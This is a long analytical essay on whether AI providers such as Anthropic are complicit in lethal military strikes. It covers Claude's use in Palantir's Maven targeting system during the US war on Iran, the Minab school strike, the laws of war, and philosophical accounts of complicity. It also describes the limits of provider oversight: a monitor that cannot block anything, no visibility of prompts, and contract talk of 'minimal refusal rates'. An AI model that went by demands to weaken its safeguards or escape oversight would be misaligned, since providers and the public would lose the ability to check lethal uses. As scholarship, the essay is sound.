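# When a general-purpose AI provider becomes complicit in lethal military operations

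## How language models reach military targeting

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents and carry out tasks described in plain language. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The companies that make these models, known as providers, sell them for general use, so the same technology that drafts a school essay can also read an intercepted message. Since 2024 their customers have included armed forces, which use the models to sort intelligence, propose targets and plan strikes.

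When such a strike kills people unlawfully, the state and the people who ordered it are the most obviously responsible. The provider may also be complicit, meaning responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Legal and moral tests of complicity depend on what the model did, whose hands it passed through, and what its maker could see. The best-documented case so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Much of the detail is public only because a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms went to court.

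### From the provider to the strike

After training a model and handing it over, Anthropic has almost no role in deploying it on military systems. Neither side disputed this in *Anthropic v. Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025, the department has used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Before a new version goes into operational use, outside cloud companies and the department both test it by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with baselines and human work. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

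The integrator comes next. This is a contractor that builds the model into a larger military system. Here the integrator is Palantir, a data analytics company, and the system is the Maven Smart System. The fullest public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project. Google helped with the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in. Maven's users reach language models through AIP, a software layer where they can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants with access to particular data and tools, or build small functions without writing code. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude to classified networks this way. An analyst who uses Claude inside Maven is therefore using a Palantir product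 on data that Palantir's software has pulled together, and need never deal with Anthropic.

In Maven, the analyst sees a map. The system drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Computer-vision models, an older and narrower kind of AI, first find possible targets in satellite or drone footage and put a yellow box round each one. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. Language models work on the resulting detections. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can absorb thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. They can also help an analyst work out what an enemy intends and how to respond.

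Anthropic told the court that AI systems merge satellite images and signals intercepts from many sources into a single picture. It said Claude Gov can analyse the data to "identify threats" and "deliver structured, actionable intelligence within seconds" (quoted in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations*, 2026). This is a company's account of what its product can do, but it is also the firmest evidence available that the provider knew the product suited this kind of work.

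In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the commander then picks a detected target and compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The commander chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effects through the same sensors. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have Maven and Claude together draw up target lists by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the combined system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

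The evidence for this account is weak in places. Some of it comes from Palantir's own documentation and publicity, and the clearest demonstration of an AI assistant proposing courses of action dates from 2023, when it illustrated features that Palantir still planned to build. It is also hard to tell which component does which job. Computer vision finds vehicles in video frames, and the "recommendation algorithm" that ranks strike aircraft may not include a language model. An unnamed official in Manson's book credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS gives no measurement behind either number, but if the official is right, Claude's part was large.

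### A person still decides

Maven is a decision-support system, in which software analyses data and makes recommendations and a person formally decides. A fully autonomous weapon selects a target and fires without anyone confirming the individual attack. Nearly all the public argument has been about autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about them (and about mass surveillance of Americans). The company's restrictions did not cover decision support.

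*Testing the Limits*, by Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law, argues that a ban on fully autonomous weapons puts the line in the wrong place, because it sets a very low bar and draws attention away from tools that already select, rank and validate targets. Such tools shorten the time for each decision, and people defer to their output because it looks authoritative, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A Tech Justice Law Project brief cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated advice that they could have checked. The brief is advocacy and takes the result from a magazine article, so it is weak evidence about trained targeting officers. Over-reliance on AI is still a common worry. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports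 the same concern about command centres from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a Georgetown University research centre.

Software that gathers targeting data could also, in principle, give officers more time to examine each target. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that before these tools analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour. Whether it does so depends on how a military uses the time saved, and exercise results point towards smaller staffs. In 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff behind it, so each person was responsible for far more of the work.

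Testing could in theory show whether human review remains reliable at that pace. Shoker and Dorsey report that providers do not test military decision support when deciding whether a model is safe to sell. Providers mostly evaluate models in static conditions, but tests need to cover the whole system in which a model is used, including the interface, the chain of command and the tempo. The department's own tests, as the court described them, compare a model's answers with reference answers, so they don't measure how a tired officer handles the four-hundredth recommendation of a shift.

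### What is known about Iran

CSIS reports that the United States, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about ten times what had been possible before. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The often-repeated figure of 1,000 a day, if it counts strikes, therefore fits the opening of the war but not the whole campaign. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, militaries in China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain also use AI in targeting, but the scale and pace of the US strikes seem to be new. The number of strikes depends on bombers and missiles as much as software, and doesn't show how many of the targets a language model proposed.

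Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on 11 March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described how Maven takes a user from identifying a target to striking it. Neither named Claude in the remarks that Klare quotes, but its use in the war is well established. In a passage of its own court motion that the Tech Justice Law Project points to, Anthropic noted that a senior US official had acknowledged the use of Claude in active operations in Iran.

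Accounts of Claude's role in the Iran campaign come from newspapers and unnamed sources. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reproduces part of a Washington Post report that relied on three people familiar with Maven. They said the system was helping to identify targets in real time and prioritise them, and two of them said most of the military used Claude and Maven together daily. The Decoder summarises other details from the Post, which reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It also cites the Guardian's report that the system recommended weapons based on stock levels and past performance, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

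Those sentences are about "the system", meaning Maven and everything inside it. The Tech Justice Law Project goes further, citing the Post for its claim that Claude itself identified and prioritised the targets. That may well be true, and the Wall Street Journal also reported that Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification". But no public document traces a particular target to a particular answer from Claude, and anyone who wants to hold Anthropic responsible for a particular death would need that kind of evidence.

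### Who supplies what in late 2026

Claude was the first leading model on the military's classified networks, and for a while it was the only one in Maven. That ended when Anthropic refused a clause allowing "all lawful uses" and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. The California court struck down the blacklisting in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld it in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In May the Pentagon had already signed agreements for its classified networks with seven other companies. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (the parent company of xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models.

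Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", as had about 90 per cent of the classified work overall (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). But the BBC's sources also said that Claude had stayed in use until the start of that month, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). The two accounts are consistent only if the remaining work ran outside Maven. An outsider cannot be sure whose model the analysts were using for a strike in the summer of 2026.

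On the unclassified side, the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, offered Gemini first and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

| Company | What it supplies to the US military | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Gov, in Maven and other classified systems | Out since about the start of October |
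| OpenAI | ChatGPT in Maven and on GenAI.mil; classified-network agreement | Active |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok in Maven and on GenAI.mil; classified-network agreement | Active |
| Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil; classified-network agreement | Active; no public confirmation of use in Maven |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection | Classified-network agreements | Signed in May |
| Palantir | Maven itself, as integrator | Active and expanding |

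Palantir has remained the integrator while the models behind its software have changed, and it says the software can run on many different models. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO allies also use Maven. The Israeli military has used commercial models from American companies in its operations.

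### What the provider can see and change

The version of Claude available to ordinary customers has several protections. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and users accept a usage policy that prohibits certain applications. These protections affected the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version refused some of its prompts and Anthropic had to work with partners to make the model usable for the agency. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's consumer product also declines requests to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

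Claude Gov keeps only some of these safeguards. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found the following facts undisputed. A monitor records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or alter what the model does. By January 2026, the usage policy for military partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The policy is "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts or directly see how the department uses the model. It also cannot change or shut down a deployed model. The model stays the same until it is replaced by a new one, which the customer tests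 first.

Most of these facts come from Anthropic's own declarations. The company had a motive to stress how little it controlled, because the government was calling it a potential saboteur. The government had an equally strong motive to prove otherwise, but it offered no evidence of a back door and eventually retreated from the claim. The findings are therefore about as reliable as facts of this kind get, but they cover only Anthropic and Claude Gov. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 contract amendment before releasing it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sees more than Anthropic does.

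The same paperwork suggests that OpenAI's military models may be more compliant too. One contract document describes them as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed the document as final, then retracted that. The correct version had not appeared when The Intercept published in September.

A provider that cannot directly see how its models are used can still find out in other ways. When the Pentagon announced its July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, it named Maven among the platforms where their models would run, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the contracts, which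 were released because of a lawsuit, allow for briefings to the companies on operational missions and threats and provide for joint exercises with the military. It also reports that OpenAI's February amendment lets its engineers deploy to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. The documents do not show which briefings took place or what anyone learned from them.

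Companies also share information about military use informally. Before the blacklisting, an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in one operation. The court could not tell whether the concern was legal, moral or technical, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the department that the company had no objection. But when a reporter asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

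A provider in this position knows in general that its model helps a military choose targets, and has built a version for that customer, but may know little or nothing about a particular strike. It is unclear which of these facts bear on complicity. The general knowledge might be enough to make the provider complicit, or its ignorance of the strike might excuse it. The approving officer's decision might relieve the company of responsibility, or the two might share it. It is also far from obvious whether ignorance should count in a provider's favor when it agreed to sell a product whose use it could not monitor.

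## Which killings are unlawful

An accomplice shares in someone else's wrong, so a provider can be complicit in a killing only if the killing was wrong. This is hard to settle in war, because the law lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers and, within limits, cause civilian deaths they foresee. A photograph of a bombed building doesn't show whether anyone broke the law, because that depends on what the attackers were aiming at and how carefully they had checked the target.

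### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three main rules for attacks. Their fullest written version is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that much of it binds every state as custom.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A school is normally not a military objective, but it becomes one when a mortar team is on its roof. The rule also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

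Proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a court looks at what the commander could reasonably have expected, not only at how many people died. Commanders have considerable latitude because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

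Under the rule on precautions, people who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. If there is doubt about a school, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is civilian, and in 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual. These duties also apply when software proposes the target. As the Tech Justice Law Project points out, the UN General Assembly affirmed in 2024 that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life.

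### From lawful strike to war crime

These rules, together with the separate law on when states may go to war, produce five kinds of case.

| Case | Example | Does it breach the laws of war? | Is it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful strike | A missile destroys a radar station and kills its crew | No | No |
| Honest mistake | Officers make every feasible check, but a school moved into the old barracks last week | No, on the usual view | No |
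| Failure to take precautions | Officers rely on an old file that they could have updated | Yes | Not without a guilty state of mind |
| War crime | Officers attack a building that they know is a school | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful strike in an illegal war | The radar station again, but the attacking state had no right to use force | No, though the state has violated the UN Charter | No, though its leaders may be guilty of aggression |

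People who make honest mistakes in war are usually judged by the situation as it appeared to them. This view goes back to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the Finnmark charge for this reason. Some lawyers think that a state which kills civilians through a reasonable mistake has still broken the rule of distinction, even if nobody is to blame. Either way, the defence of honest mistake covers only people who used the information they could reasonably have obtained.

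A war crime also requires a mental element, a state of mind that the prosecutor must prove. Courts differ on what is enough. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have read that rule as excluding recklessness, which means seeing an unjustified risk and taking it anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo, it held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as wilful, but that a negligent one, where the attacker should have noticed the risk and didn't, cannot.

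An officer who carelessly mistakes a school for a barracks may have breached the duty of precaution without committing a war crime. The Pentagon accepted this distinction for its own forces after an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but they didn't call the attack a war crime because nobody involved had known that the building was a hospital.

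Whether an unlawful killing is also a crime matters for accomplices too. Aiding and abetting, the criminal form of complicity, requires a crime. A state can share responsibility for a legal breach that is not a crime, and moral complicity requires only that the killing be wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but Amnesty International's study of satellite images shows that a wall went up between the two between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.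 NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded that the missile was probably part of a precision attack on the base.

American responsibility is well supported, though the government has not formally accepted it. Within two weeks, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told reporters (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had "reasonable grounds to believe" US forces were responsible (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on years-old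 failures that needed more examination. The Pentagon had still not published its findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Reported death tolls vary. In March, NPR gave some 165 dead, Livingstone at least 168 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175, a figure that the Tech Justice Law Project repeated in June. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total. The autumn figures are lower. O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. *Bloomberg* (2026), Vedomosti's summary of a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal review, gives more than 150 dead and 123 children. The UN mission's figures are close to these, but Reuters attributes the mission's figures to Iranian officials, so they are not a fully independent check. Every source that counts the children separately gives a figure above 100.

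Reports agree that outdated intelligence contributed to the strike. American files still listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems did not exchange data (The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times). Three sources told CNN that senior officials had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared as alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The internal review reportedly also cites cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm and reliance on Palantir's AI system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

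It is much less clear what the AI did wrong. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Reviewers who had only the old data, and did not compare new satellite photographs with earlier ones, would have had little reason to doubt the target. This account is compatible with the review. Vedomosti's summary mentions excessive trust in AI, which is also a human failing. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role. In June, President Trump said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school.

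Trump's reply, if true, rules out a deliberate attack on children and leaves the other possibilities open. The strike was unlawful. The UN mission found no evidence of military use and concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, so the civilian deaths were not incidental to an attack on a lawful target. An honest mistake by the military as a whole also looks unlikely, even if the last officer to review the file made one. Checking was feasible because the wall had been visible from space for a decade and the school was on the internet. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions, and the public evidence strongly supports that conclusion.

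The UN mission went further and called the strike a war crime. It considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target "more than mere negligence", because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and gone ahead. This is a finding of recklessness. The same mission made a graver finding about Israel's 2025 strike on Evin prison in Tehran, that the attackers had intentionally targeted a civilian object (Farge, 2026, *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*).

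Recklessness would satisfy the Yugoslavia tribunal's test but probably not the Rome Statute's. The mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was reckless. The analyst who knew about the changes did not order the strike, and whoever ordered it may not have known about them. The ignored alerts could establish an individual's recklessness if the officials who dismissed them also approved this target, or knew that it rested on one of the outdated files. The Pentagon's unpublished findings probably bear on this. On the current evidence, the Minab strike very likely breached the duty of precaution and was possibly a war crime.

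### The argument from speed

In June 2026, five organisations, including the Tech Justice Law Project, filed an amicus brief (a submission from non-parties) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They supported neither side and argued that the military was already using Claude illegally, even with a person approving each strike.

The groups' argument begins with the duty to assess each target individually, along with the likely consequences of attacking it. AI has cut the time between identifying a target and striking it from days or weeks to seconds. Its recommendations rest on terabytes of data, each terabyte enough to hold about a million books, so an officer with a few seconds cannot check what is behind them. An officer who does stop to check gives up the speed that was the reason for using the software. The groups conclude that the military can have this speed only by deciding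 in advance not to comply with the law, and that approving any recommendation without checking it is a violation, even if the target turns out to be genuine.

They support this with the department's statement in its AI strategy that "speed wins" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about "stupid" rules of engagement. They also cite reports from Gaza that Israeli soldiers spent seconds on each target an AI system had selected, and sometimes checked only that the person was male.

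Skipping a feasible check does breach the duty of precaution, regardless of who is in the building, but the factual premise is weaker than this legal one. Anthropic's phrase "within seconds" describes how fast Claude produces an intelligence analysis, not how long an officer spends reading it. The Gaza reports concern a different army and different software, and the groups cite no measured review time for American strikes in Iran. A single team reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour.

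A military lawyer could make the stronger reply that verification need not happen in those seconds. The law sets no minimum time. Armed forces build files on fixed sites such as naval bases over months or years, and software can then speed up matching an approved target to an aircraft. Minab gives this reply some support. The file was years old, and the note that would have corrected it went astray in 2019, long before anyone was working at the pace of the Iran war. Slow and purely human targeting goes wrong too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

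This reply makes Minab harder to excuse, because the United States chose the day the war began and so had time to recheck fixed targets before launching the first missile. Checks also go out of date. Nor does the reply cover targets that a system proposes during the fighting, for which there may be no older file. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review such material is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. A crew under fire may have only seconds, but a headquarters working through a list of warehouses can usually wait. It shouldn't be able to call a check unfeasible because it has chosen to hurry.

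The brief's conclusion is therefore too broad. An attack is unlawful if the people who approved it skipped a check they could have made. Fast systems make that more likely, but someone still has to show that it happened in a given strike or was the general practice. Reviewing results might provide evidence of a general practice. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that militaries rarely ask for their AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get those features.

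The groups also describe these attacks as war crimes, which requires the mental element as well. A commander who knows that staff approve targets without reading them is at least close to recklessness. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of 13,000 targets were civilian. The commander could be nearly certain that about 130 strikes would hit civilian targets without knowing which ones. It is unsettled whether such statistical knowledge is enough for a crime, since every large air campaign has some rate of error and courts try particular attacks. A provider could have the same kind of knowledge without seeing a single strike.

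### Lawful killing in an illegal war

Whether the United States had any right to attack Iran is a separate matter. The UN Charter forbids the use of force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. The Trump administration has variously given protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and self-defence as its reasons. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that most international lawyers reject most of these reasons. Using force in anticipation of an attack requires an imminent threat; a long-standing danger is not enough. The killing of protesters had peaked a month before the strikes began. The UN mission said within days that the US and Israeli attacks ran counter to the Charter (TimesLIVE, 2026).

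Even if these lawyers are right, the laws of war apply equally to both sides, so an American pilot who destroys an Iranian radar station and its crew commits no war crime. The state is responsible for the wrong and owes reparation, and other states must not help it commit the wrong. The UN Human Rights Committee went further in 2018, holding that a state violates the right to life of anyone it kills through an act of aggression. On that view, the radar crew's deaths would also be unlawful. The United States doesn't accept that the treaty the Committee was interpreting binds it outside its own territory.

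Individuals can be guilty of the crime of aggression only if they hold a position from which they can direct their state's political or military action. The Rome Statute applies this condition to accomplices too. One reason is that ordinary soldiers neither decide on wars nor have the information to judge them. Another is that soldiers would have less reason to obey the rules on how to fight if the law already treated them as criminals for taking part. The Nuremberg judges who tried the directors of IG Farben, a German chemical company that had supplied Hitler's wars, acquitted them all of waging aggressive war. The judges reasoned that once the crime reached beyond the leaders, there was no clear line between the guilty and the mass of the population. Under this rule, a chief executive who sells a language model to the Pentagon almost certainly cannot be convicted of aggression. D'Alessandra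 adds that the International Criminal Court's rules on aggression exclude nationals of states that have not joined the court, such as the United States.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that the moral position is quite different. On his account, people lose their right not to be killed by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, so soldiers who defend their country against an unjust attack keep that right. If a bank guard draws a gun on a robber, the robber can't shoot the guard and plead self-defence, and McMahan thinks that soldiers on the unjust side are in the robber's position. Nor can they justify civilian deaths by the military advantage gained, since advantage in an unjust cause is not a good that could outweigh those deaths. On this view, killing the radar crew can be wrong even when it is lawful. McMahan would nevertheless leave the law roughly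 as it is, because both sides usually believe that they are in the right and no court can settle the matter while they fight.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the classic statement of the opposing view, holds leaders responsible for starting an unjust war and soldiers only for how they fight in it. He argues that soldiers on both sides lose their immunity from attack by becoming dangerous to one another, and that most of them serve because of conscription, loyalty or trust in their government. In 2006 Walzer replied that McMahan had described what individual responsibility in war would be like if war were a peacetime activity.

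McMahan seems to be right about the killing itself. Coercion and ignorance are good reasons not to blame a conscript, but they don't explain why the person on the other side lost the right to live. Showing that the Iran war was illegal isn't enough to apply his view to it, because a war can violate the Charter and still have a just cause, as some people believe of interventions to stop massacres. If this war had no just cause, though, the wrongs a provider might have contributed to include many strikes on purely military targets, which far outnumber strikes like Minab. Walzer's excuses would be of little help to the provider, because software companies aren't conscripted, and Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause shows that one can turn its government down, though not without consequences.

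## Moral complicity

Someone who helps another person do wrong can be morally complicit even if no court could convict them. Philosophers agree about easy cases, such as a getaway driver who knows about the robbery, but disagree about helpers whose help was not needed and about helpers who did not care whether the wrong succeeded. A company that sells a language model to an army may fit both of these descriptions.

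### Taking part and making a difference

In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) starts with harms that many people cause together. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 aircraft carrying 8,000 crew took part, and the firestorm killed some 35,000 civilians (historians now put the number closer to 25,000). As the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, 999 bombers would have killed just as many people. Every crewman could truthfully say that he had made no difference to the outcome and had no control over it, so nobody is responsible for the bombing if people are responsible only for the differences they make.

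Kutz drops that condition. Under his Complicity Principle, people are accountable for a wrong that others do if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own share makes. They need only a participatory intention, which is the intention to do their part in what the group is doing. In a later chapter, *Complicitous Accountability*, he adds that the form of accountability depends on a person's relationship to the victims and to onlookers. The blog post doesn't accuse a Dresden navigator of homicide, but says there would be something morally wrong with one who didn't care about the firestorm because the raid would have gone ahead without him.

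It is unclear whether a provider has this kind of intention. OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to deploy to the headquarters that run operations, and engineers who do so could easily have it. A company that hands over a model and never sees it again looks more like the gun dealer in Kutz's book, who fails to check a customer's police record and so makes a bank robbery possible. Kutz asks whether the dealer counts as one of the robbers. He discusses participation separately from facilitation, which is helping others do wrong without intending to promote the wrong. It also matters what the company joined. The Dresden crews all meant to carry out the raid, which was itself the wrong, but someone who means to help an air campaign doesn't necessarily mean to help bomb a school.

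John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, keeps the condition that Kutz drops. He argues that accomplices do make a difference to the world, through the principal, the person who commits the wrong. When a client pays a hitman, the payment causes the death, but only the hitman is the killer, because nobody can commit a killing through another responsible person. The client is an accomplice, and the hitman's free choice to shoot doesn't excuse the client. By the same reasoning, an officer's decision to approve a strike makes the provider an accomplice rather than a killer, but doesn't relieve it of responsibility.

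Gardner, though, thinks a person is complicit only if their help contributes to the wrong. If a burglar leaves a borrowed crowbar in the van, the lender has only tried to assist. Likewise, a company isn't complicit in an officer's strike if the officer never used its model's summary, directly or through anyone else's work.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied that help can be enough for complicity if it might have made a difference, like a second set of burglary tools carried in case the first breaks. His main example is the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 arguing that laws against torture did not protect certain detainees. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memoranda, and some may have happened before the lawyers wrote them. Kutz still considers the lawyers morally tainted because they tried to provide cover for the policy.

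This disagreement affects how much evidence a critic of Anthropic needs. No public document traces a target in Iran to an answer from Claude. On Gardner's view, the company's complicity in any particular strike is therefore unproved, but on Kutz's view the missing evidence matters much less, as long as the company's help could have contributed to the strike.

### Knowing contribution

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less than either in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On their account, people are complicit if they voluntarily do something that contributes, or could contribute, to someone else's wrong, and know both that they are contributing and that the other person is doing wrong. They count culpable ignorance as knowledge.

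Lepora and Goodin don't require the helper to share the wrongdoer's purpose. In their example, a woman pays a doctor a huge sum to prescribe a drug so that she can sedate her husband and see her lover. The doctor knows the plan but cares only about the money, and they still count the doctor as complicit. They criticise Kutz for failing to distinguish participating in a project, which people do from inside it, from contributing to it, which they can do from outside, as when a householder gives money to a Scout troop without joining it. A person who meets their conditions for complicity has "a case to answer", but may have a good answer.

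This threshold fits software companies better than Kutz's. A provider may sell to an army for money, out of patriotism or to gain influence over how the army uses AI, and none of these motives requires it to want any particular strike. Kutz's test, which is based on joining in, would count a company with engineers at military headquarters as complicit but could miss one that sold the same model through a contractor, even if both knew the same things. His account is still useful for judging the engineers, who may each be able to say that the work would have gone on without them.

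### Grading the contribution

Lepora and Goodin's threshold is low, so a great many people will meet it. They therefore need a way to separate serious cases from trivial ones. In the book, Lepora and Goodin make blameworthiness a function of four factors: the badness of the wrong, responsibility for the contribution, the extent of the contribution, and the extent of shared purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the arithmetic:

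blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

The result is what philosophers call *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame before anyone weighs the good that the act also did.

**Badness (B)** is how bad the wrong itself is, regardless of how much its perpetrator is to blame. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam forces Jim to kill a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. A provider therefore can't lower its own score by showing that the officer who committed a wrong was under pressure.

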